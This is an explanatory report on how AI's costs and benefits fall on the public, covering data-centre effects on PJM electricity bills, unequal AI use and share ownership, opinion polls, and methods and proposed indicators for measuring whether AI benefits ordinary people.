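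Much of an electricity bill pays for power stations and lines, which cost about the same however much electricity people use. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a million megawatt-hours, so a home that uses one megawatt-hour a month pays $100 a month towards those costs. A data centre then buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours a year. If the existing plants and lines can supply it, the data centre shares the same fixed costs and the household pays $80. But if the utility has to spend another $40 million a year on new plants and lines, and charges everyone the same rate, the household pays $112.

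Regulators can avoid that increase by making the data centre pay the whole $40 million on top of its share of the older costs, which brings the household's payment back to $80. But if the data centre closes early, the remaining customers might have to cover all $140 million, and the household would pay $140.

PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC, has no spare capacity. Every year it holds an auction to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The most expensive plant it needs sets the price for all of them. If PJM needs 100 plants and each bids $10, the total is $1,000. If it needs one more plant and that plant bids $30, all 101 plants get $30 and the total is $3,030. PJM's independent market monitor, Joseph Bowring, explained in Broadband Breakfast's *Data Centers Are Increasing Consumer Energy Costs In Mid-Atlantic, Say Panelists* (2026) that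 this is why every customer pays more when data centres increase demand.

Hammer's *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States* gives the auction prices and the monitor's estimates of how much data centres added to costs.

| Year of supply, from June | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Part due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | not given |
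| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The last three auction prices hit a cap set by regulators, which also limits how much of the cost the monitor can attribute to data centres. According to Phillips's *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap. The cap protects households for now, but the auction attracted only 525 megawatts of new supply and left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its target.

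The DC Office of the People's Counsel (2025), which represents the city's utility customers, calculated that the 2025/26 auction raised household bills by 9%, or $10 a month. The monitor estimated that the auction would have cost $5.4 billion without data centres, which means they caused about three-quarters of the increase from the year before, or about $7.50 of the $10. The monitor also estimated that data centres added $11.11 to the wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, or about $11 a month for a household that uses one megawatt-hour a month.

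Bills in New Jersey rose more, by between $22.67 and $28.02 a month in June 2025, according to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*. The state's utility board said PJM's capacity prices were the main cause, but it did not say how much of the increase came from data centres.

### How much of the increase is due to AI?

Data centres also run video streaming, online shops and company databases, so AI's share of these costs is smaller than the data centres' share. Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the 2027/28 estimate relates to data centres that companies had not yet built. If companies cancel some of them, households will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

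PJM's own rules also raised prices. The newsletter SemiAnalysis argues that PJM undercounts the capacity of its existing power plants by about 4 gigawatts, partly because it ignores how much better they run in winter, and that this mistake cost customers about $12 billion from 2025 to 2027. The DC Office of the People's Counsel also attributes higher prices to a change in how PJM rates power plants and to its decision to leave two sets of plants out of the auction.

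The monitor and SemiAnalysis can both be largely right, because the two causes overlap. Suppose a grid has 103 units of supply and needs 100. Data centres raise the need to 103, and a new rule cuts the supply that counts to 100. Either change alone would leave just enough supply, but together they cause a shortage and the price jumps. Undoing either one would prevent the jump, so each seems responsible for all of it. The $29.4 billion that the monitor attributes to data centres over four auctions is therefore a reasonable estimate of what customers would have saved without them, but other causes could account for much of the same money.

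Households' future bills depend partly on how regulators divide the cost of new supply. PJM plans to fill the shortage through a special purchase, with contracts of up to 15 years. Its first proposal would have spread the cost across all customers in each area. Maryland's consumer advocate estimated that this could cost households up to $10.63 a month in one part of the state and 39 cents in another. In September 2026 federal regulators suspended the plan for five months, largely because of doubts about who should pay. PJM's revised version ties each area's share to its growth in large users such as data centres. Hall (2026) reports in *Electricity grid watchdog warns of higher prices after delayed PJM market reforms* that, according to the market monitor, delays in reforming the market could add another $5 billion to $10 billion to bills.

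An extra $7 to $11 a month is close to the $11.48 that a month of AI was worth to the median US user in March 2026. Some users in PJM's region may therefore gain little overall, and a household where nobody uses AI just loses the money. Households in the region are also paying for computing that serves people far outside it.

### Bad information and fraud

Wrong answers from chatbots can also harm people, and many are exposed to them. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 20% of US adults use chatbots for medical advice and 13% for news. In the British trial, chatbot users did worse than other participants at identifying medical conditions, but the patients were imaginary, so the trial can't show how many real people are harmed.

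Fraud is harder to measure because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI to write a message or imitate a voice, and some would have lost the money without AI. A count of only the cases victims recognised would miss many others, and even a complete count of frauds involving AI would overstate the harm it caused.

### Who uses AI

The figures below are Microsoft's estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI in each period. They come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*. The Global North is roughly the world's richer countries, and the Global South is the rest.

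| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 |

The gap in AI use between the Global North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says. But the number of users grew by about 8% in both in 2025, and the North's grew only slightly faster in early 2026. The South has about four times as many working-age people, so these figures imply that roughly seven in ten of the world's AI users live there.

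Wealth doesn't explain all the differences in AI use between countries. Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) reports a usage rate of 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates but 31.3% in the United States, where most of the leading models come from. These are Microsoft's estimates, based on data from its own products and adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, so the exact levels are uncertain.

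In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults whether they ever use a chatbot, and 49% said yes.

| Group of US adults | Share who use a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Lower income | 41% |
| Middle income | 49% |
| Upper income | 66% |
| Aged 18–29 | 66% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% |

For a family of three, lower income means less than about $52,000 a year and upper income means more than about $156,000.

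Europe has an even steeper divide by age. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* found that in 2025, 64% of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74. The overall rate was 18% in Romania and 56% in Norway, which is outside the EU. According to Euronews (2026), highly educated people used AI most in every EU country analysed except Ireland, and the highest-income households were the main users in 22 countries.

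The age gap in ChatGPT use may be narrowing in the United States. In Pew's surveys, the share of people aged 65 and over who use it rose from 10% in 2025 to 19% in 2026, while the share among those under 30 rose from 58% to 61%. But Pew changed its question between the two surveys, which may have affected the answers.

### Why free access is not enough

Some people miss out on free chatbots because they have never heard of them. In Pew's survey, 20% of lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income adults. Elsewhere, people lack more basic things. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* lists electricity, an internet connection, digital skills and a language that the model handles well. AI companies can do the most about language, and Microsoft says that models' improved Japanese helped increase use in Japan.

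People who use the same free model may still gain very different amounts from it. A consultant who writes reports all day can use a chatbot for hours, but a hospital cleaner has few tasks it can help with. The consultant is also more likely to notice a wrong answer about a familiar subject, and can more easily afford a subscription when the free version reaches its limit. About one in six US chatbot users told Pew they had little or no confidence in their ability to use chatbots.

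### Who owns the gains

People who own shares in AI companies and their suppliers can gain without using AI. But share ownership is far more concentrated than chatbot use. According to the Federal Reserve's wealth statistics, the richest 10% of US households have in recent years held nearly 90% of the shares that households own directly or through investment funds, and the poorer half has held about 1%.

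If AI added $1 trillion to the value of those shares, and everyone owned the same mix of them, the poorer half would gain an average of about $150 per household and the richest tenth about $65,000. These figures leave out workplace pensions, which spread the gains somewhat more widely. Gains in companies that have not yet sold shares to the public go mostly to founders, employees and large investors.

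In a December 2025 Fox News poll, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 44% of voters thought AI would increase income inequality over the next five years and 20% thought it would reduce it.

### Fear for the future and benefits today

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

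The wording of a survey question can greatly change how positive people appear to be about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with randomly recruited participants. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 9% were more excited. Ipsos found that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. The share with a positive view ranges from 9% to 42%, but negative views were more common in all five surveys. Negative views have also become more common. In 2021, about twice as many people were mainly concerned as were mainly excited, and by 2026 it was more than five times as many.

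Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* ranks Americans among the most pessimistic about AI. In the company's 2026 survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

In November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures on them that CNBC counted across ten states. These places may have been unusually hostile, since local disputes often lead to such measures. But The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 72% of adults nationally would oppose a new data centre in their community.

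Those votes reflected concerns about cost as well as opinions of AI. In an earlier Politico poll, 37% supported a new data centre in their area, but only 23% did if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. By the monitor's estimates, many households in PJM's region already pay more than that extra $5.

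People are much more positive about what chatbots currently do for them. Gottfried and colleagues asked users whether chatbots help or hurt them in five ways. The table gives the answers as shares of all US adults, about half of whom don't use chatbots.

| Effect of chatbots on the person's | Helps | Hurts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| Knowledge of what is going on | 28% | 5% | 16% |
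| Creativity | 21% | 11% | 17% |
| Happiness | 8% | 5% | 36% |
| Relationships | 6% | 7% | 35% |

Among chatbot users, 61% said the tools made them more productive. People can misjudge their own productivity, as the programmers METR studied did, so these answers are better evidence that users are satisfied than that they save time. The low figure for happiness fits the trials that found little effect on wellbeing.

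In the same survey, 40% of adults expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and only 16% expected it to be good. The two sets of answers don't conflict, since a chatbot can save someone an hour today and still threaten their job later. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that more workers expected AI to make their own work easier than harder, but they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. Of all age groups, adults under 30 use chatbots the most and are the most likely to expect AI to harm them personally.

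Expectations also differ by income. Among upper-income adults, 34% think AI will affect them personally for the better over the next 20 years and 24% for the worse. Among lower-income adults, 17% expect to benefit and 32% expect to be worse off.

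## How to measure whether AI progress benefits the public

Polls record what people expect from AI, but they can't show what it has done for them. No single statistic covers pay, health, learning and free time, and all of these change for reasons unrelated to AI. Statistical offices, universities and AI companies announced several new data programmes in 2025 and 2026, but many track how much people use AI rather than whether it helps them.

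### What the available measures cover

| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GDP and productivity | Goods and services that people pay for | Free services, unpaid work, and who gets the gains |
| GDP-B | What new and free goods are worth to their users | Harm to other people |
| Counts of use | How far AI has spread | Whether it helped |
| Health, learning and income statistics | Results that matter to people | The cause of any change |
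| Time diaries | Hours of work, chores and leisure | How much people got done in those hours |
| Life satisfaction | How people judge their lives as a whole | Effects too small to stand out |

GDP changes when an activity moves between paid and unpaid work, even if people are no better or worse off. Social Europe's *Unpaid Work in the AI Age* points out that US and British growth figures rose in the 1970s and 1980s partly because married women moved from unpaid work at home into paid jobs. AI could lower growth figures if people use it to do things they used to pay a professional for.

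GDP also undercounts the benefits of new inventions. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, from Faster, Please!, repeats an example from the economists Philip Trammell and Charles I. Jones. Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. If AI produced a drug like that, GDP would include the $10 spent on it but not the value of the life it saved.

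*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023), where the B stands for benefits, aims to fill these gaps by adding the value of new and free goods to ordinary growth figures. It measures that value by how much money people would need to give the goods up, and estimates that Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to growth in US welfare. Applying the same logic to generative AI, whose consumer surplus rose by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, would add roughly 0.2 points to US growth.

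Users of free services also give up data and attention. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that people already subtract those losses when they decide how much money they would need to go without a service. But users have no reason to subtract harm to others. If a scammer values a chatbot at $100 a month, GDP-B rises by $100. Brookings therefore proposes that a full account of AI also deduct harms such as cyberattacks, lost privacy and lower incomes for writers and artists.

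Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on the question asked. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag (2026) found estimates for 2025 ranging from 9% to 78%. The highest came from a survey of executives that also counted robots and self-driving vehicles. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking whether businesses used AI to produce goods and services and began asking whether they used it in "any business function". The share that said yes jumped from 10% to 17%.

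Figures for the amount of AI produced are even less informative about public benefit. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate that quality-adjusted US output of AI was growing about 2,600% a year in 2025, but the total value US users placed on AI rose 58% in the year to July 2026. Brookings suggests an index of the tokens AI companies process, broken down by industry and region. The index would be quick to produce, but it would rise if models simply wrote longer answers.

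Time diaries are closer to daily life, but statisticians usually value unpaid work by the hours it takes. Two hours of tax paperwork at $20 an hour count as $40. If AI cuts the job to half an hour, the recorded value falls to $10, even though the tax return is the same and the person has gained 90 minutes.

Life satisfaction covers everything that matters to people, so AI's effect on it is hard to pick out. On a scale from 0 to 10, people's answers typically have a standard deviation of about two points. To reliably detect a gain of 0.05 points, a trial would need roughly 25,000 people with AI and 25,000 without it.

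### What would have happened without AI

The financial journalist Soumaya Keynes reports in *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?* that US industries whose workers said AI saved them the most time also had unusually fast productivity growth after ChatGPT's launch, compared with their own trend from 2015 to 2019. This is promising, but innovative industries may adopt AI first and also become more productive for other reasons, such as a change in how they organise work.

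Asking businesses directly is not much better. More than 95% told the Census Bureau that AI had not affected how many people they employed. Goldschlag expects such answers to become less reliable as AI spreads, because a firm that has also bought equipment and reorganised its staff can't tell which change had which effect.

A staggered introduction provides a better comparison. Suppose a health service gives its northern clinics an AI tool in January 2027 and its southern clinics the same tool a year later. These are invented waiting times for an appointment:

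| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 days | 16 days | 15 days |
| South | 22 days | 21 days | 17 days |

In 2027 waits fell by four days in the north and one day in the south, so AI's estimated effect is a three-day reduction. In 2028 the south got the tool, and waits there fell by three days more than in the north, which supports the first estimate. But the second comparison would understate the tool's effect if the northern clinics were still learning to use it in 2028. The health service should also choose by lottery which clinics get the tool first, because the keenest clinics might have improved anyway. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond similarly used the gradual introduction of an AI assistant to study customer-service agents.

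Researchers can't withhold free chatbots from the public, but they can randomise extra access. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a paid subscription with training, and a lottery gives it to half of them. Later, 60% of the winners and 20% of the others use AI regularly, and the winners average 12 more minutes of free time a week than the others. About 20% of the winners would have used AI regularly anyway, so the offer turned another 40% into regular users. If it didn't change the other winners' free time, these new users gained an average of about 30 minutes a week.

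A lottery among individuals can still give misleading results when they compete with each other. If AI helps winners write better job applications, they may get jobs that would otherwise have gone to the losers. The trial would show a gain in employment even if the total number of jobs stayed the same. Randomising by town would reduce this problem.

Linked administrative data let researchers track people after they leave a job. A survey of a company's staff leaves out people it has dismissed, but payroll and tax records show whether they found work and at what pay. Goldschlag recommends linking the Census Bureau's surveys of AI use to employment records from the state unemployment insurance systems. Most of these records don't include occupations, though Washington state already requires employers to report them. The Danish pay study shows what researchers can do with linked records, but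 they still need a good comparison group.

### The productivity J-curve

Even a well-designed comparison can be made too early to show the benefits of AI. Companies often have to clean up their data, retrain staff and redesign jobs before they benefit from a new technology. As Brookings explains, accountants usually record this work as an ordinary cost, although it is an investment. Measured productivity therefore falls before it rises, in a J-shaped curve.

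For example, a firm has 100 employees and produces $10 million a year. In year 1, ten of them stop their usual work to prepare for AI. In year 2 they return, and AI makes everyone 8% more productive.

| | Before AI | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | $10 million | $9 million | $10.8 million |
| Output with the preparation counted at $1 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10.8 million |

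Official figures first understate productivity growth, showing a 10% fall when the true change is zero, and later overstate it, showing a 20% jump when the true change is 8%.

There is some evidence of this pattern. Goldschlag cites a study of US manufacturers in which AI reduced labour productivity in the short term before growth followed. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found only small effects on productivity across the whole economy by mid-2026.

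We would expect small effects at the bottom of a J-curve, but also if AI adds little. To tell these apart, researchers need to measure the hidden investment and predict in advance when it should raise productivity. If companies have finished reorganising and productivity is still flat three years later, the J-curve is no longer a good explanation.

### An invented ledger

The figures in this example are invented. A country has 100 million adults, and 60 million of them use AI. It produces a gain worth $500 a year per user in time, money or better services. Users keep half of that gain, and employers and AI companies keep the rest. The public also bears $9 billion a year in costs, such as higher electricity bills, lost wages and harm from wrong answers.

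60 million × $500 × 50% − $9 billion = $6 billion

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Unfavourable value | Net gain | Favourable value | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 50 million | $3.5 billion | 70 million | $8.5 billion |
| Gain per person | $150 | −$4.5 billion | $1,250 | $28.5 billion |
| Share they keep | 30% | $0 | 70% | $12 billion |
| Costs | $14 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |

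Halving any of the first three numbers would reduce the result equally, but the gain per person matters most here because it is the most uncertain. It is probably the most uncertain in reality too, since counting users is much easier than finding out what AI did for them. The share people keep could also fall far enough to eliminate the benefit, even if the technology doesn't change.

The $6 billion is an average gain of $60 per adult. Suppose everyone bears $90 of the costs, but a few heavy users get most of the gains.

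| Group | Adults | Gain they keep | Net result per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 10 million | $1,100 | +$1,010 |
| Light users | 50 million | $80 | −$10 |
| Non-users | 40 million | $0 | −$90 |

The median adult is a light user who loses $10. If heavy users each gain another $300 the next year, the average gain rises from $60 to $90, but the median adult still loses $10.

### Who collects the data

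AI companies have the most detailed records of what people use AI for, but they choose what to publish and have an interest in showing that AI is useful. Google's ATLAS project compared millions of Gemini conversations with official time-use data. An adviser to the project writes in Social Europe that the share of conversations about government services and civic obligations was nearly 20 times the share of time people spend on them. This suggests that people want help with bureaucracy, but it doesn't show that AI saves them time.

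Some programmes pair companies with public or academic bodies. In June, a University of Tokyo laboratory announced the Japan AI Index with Anthropic and the Japanese AI company PKSHA (野石, 2026, *日本には、AI版のGDPや失業率が必要になるかもしれない*). The index is meant to track AI's effects on jobs, industry and education, but two of its three partners sell AI. The OECD runs its Digital Well-being Hub with Cisco, which sells network equipment. The hub covers nine areas of life, including health, social connections and work-life balance (Zarnic, 2025, *New Data for Measuring the Impact of New Technologies on People's Well-Being*). It relies partly on crowdsourced answers, and the people who volunteer them may differ from everyone else.

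The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of AI Economic Indicators in June, including monthly employment figures from ADP's payroll records. A university has less to gain from AI sales, but Stanford depends on ADP for the payroll data. Goldschlag warns that any business may stop supplying statistics when doing so is no longer profitable.

Government statisticians have the least commercial interest in the result, and their samples are more representative. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to add AI questions to its time-use survey for two years from January 2027, which is probably the most useful new programme for measuring AI's effect on ordinary life. According to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch*, it would be the first federal survey to connect AI use with a detailed record of people's activities. The results could show whether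 AI users spend less time on chores, but not whether AI is the reason.

Politicians can have a stake in the figures too. The US Labor Department is preparing an online hub for data on AI and work, including data from private companies. One of its officials told FedScoop in April that the department was coordinating the launch directly with the White House (*Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*). The White House also promotes the AI industry.

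The Workforce Transparency Act, a Senate bill supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would collect more company data. But participation would be voluntary, so companies with bad news to report could stay out. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* reports that agencies could not hold a refusal against a company.

Many of these efforts focus on paid work. An American Economic Association session on measuring AI in January 2025 excluded private use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes adding three monthly questions to the main US employment survey, all about AI at work. The questions would be cheap to add, and the answers would be easy to compare with job losses, but they would not show how AI affects patients or pupils.

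### Indicators to publish beside a capability index

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) uses a fixed rule for judging evidence, which a benefit index could copy. It compares each of 12 economic indicators with the range expected if that indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. An indicator counts as strong evidence of an AI-driven transformation only if it is in the top 5% of that range. In July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence.

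One of the two strong indicators of transformation was the share of income that goes to owners of capital. A rise in that share may be bad for workers, so evidence of transformation can't also count as evidence of public benefit.

A benefit index would also need to distinguish "no worthwhile benefit" from "not enough data". Suppose a 1% rise in pay is the smallest gain worth having. An estimated range of 0.1% to 0.6% would rule out a gain that large from AI, while a range of −1% to 3% would be too wide to tell.

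The following six indicators could appear every year beside a capability index such as the ECI. The thresholds are suggestions. Each verdict applies only to its own row, because pay could stay flat while health improves.

| Indicator | How to measure it | What would count as no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Net value to the median adult | Money people would need to give up AI, with non-users at zero, minus added costs such as electricity | Zero or less |
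| Free time | Time diaries of people who win or lose a lottery for AI access | A gain of less than 15 minutes a week |
| Real hourly pay | Linked records from workplaces that adopt AI early and late, including people who leave | Less than 1% higher after three years |
| Health | Recovery, avoidable hospital stays and deaths as clinics introduce AI in stages | No improvement for patients, even if notes or diagnoses improve |
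| Learning | Exams without AI as schools introduce it in stages | Scores no higher than in schools still waiting |
| Gains for the poorer half | The same five measures for people with below-median incomes | No gain for this group, even if the average rises |

Stanford's surveys already collect most of the data for the first indicator, and the planned time-use survey could supply baseline data for the second. The health and learning indicators are more urgent, because once every clinic and school has AI, no comparison group will be left. Health services and school authorities would have to plan a staged introduction before they buy the tools.
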